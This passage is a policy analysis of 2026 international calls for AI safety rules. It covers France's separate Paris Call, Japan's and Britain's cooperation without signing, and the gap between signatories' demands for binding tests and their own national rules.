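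A government may support a call's aims without signing it. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted France's absence from the September call in its headline. Two days after the launch, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told the Security Council that he wanted to strengthen safeguards without delay and organise global governance of AI. ChannelNews suggested that France and Britain might have preferred to launch their own texts. France did so in November. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the September call among the efforts that had "laid the groundwork". Andy Burnham wants a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. Leaders who hope to get credit for an agreement have little reason to join the 22 signatories of someone else's.

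Governments can also cooperate without signing, as Britain and Japan did by joining the Paris Call meeting. Libnanews reports that the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wanted more exchanges between countries on risk assessment but stressed that states could choose different ways of monitoring models. Japan may well share more test results with France than some signatories do.

Leaders also do the opposite, signing a request and leaving others to carry it out. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that the September signatories had "urged binding safety measures". Of the five in the table, only the EU and Germany have binding rules on frontier models. Canada, Australia and Singapore asked for mandatory testing but have not required it themselves. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, quoted by cash.ch, thinks politicians have misunderstood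 the problem, because they are losing control of the companies, not of the technology. Canada, Australia and Singapore could each require tests of the models sold in their own markets without waiting for the UN, but they would have to accept that some companies might release their models there later, or not at all.
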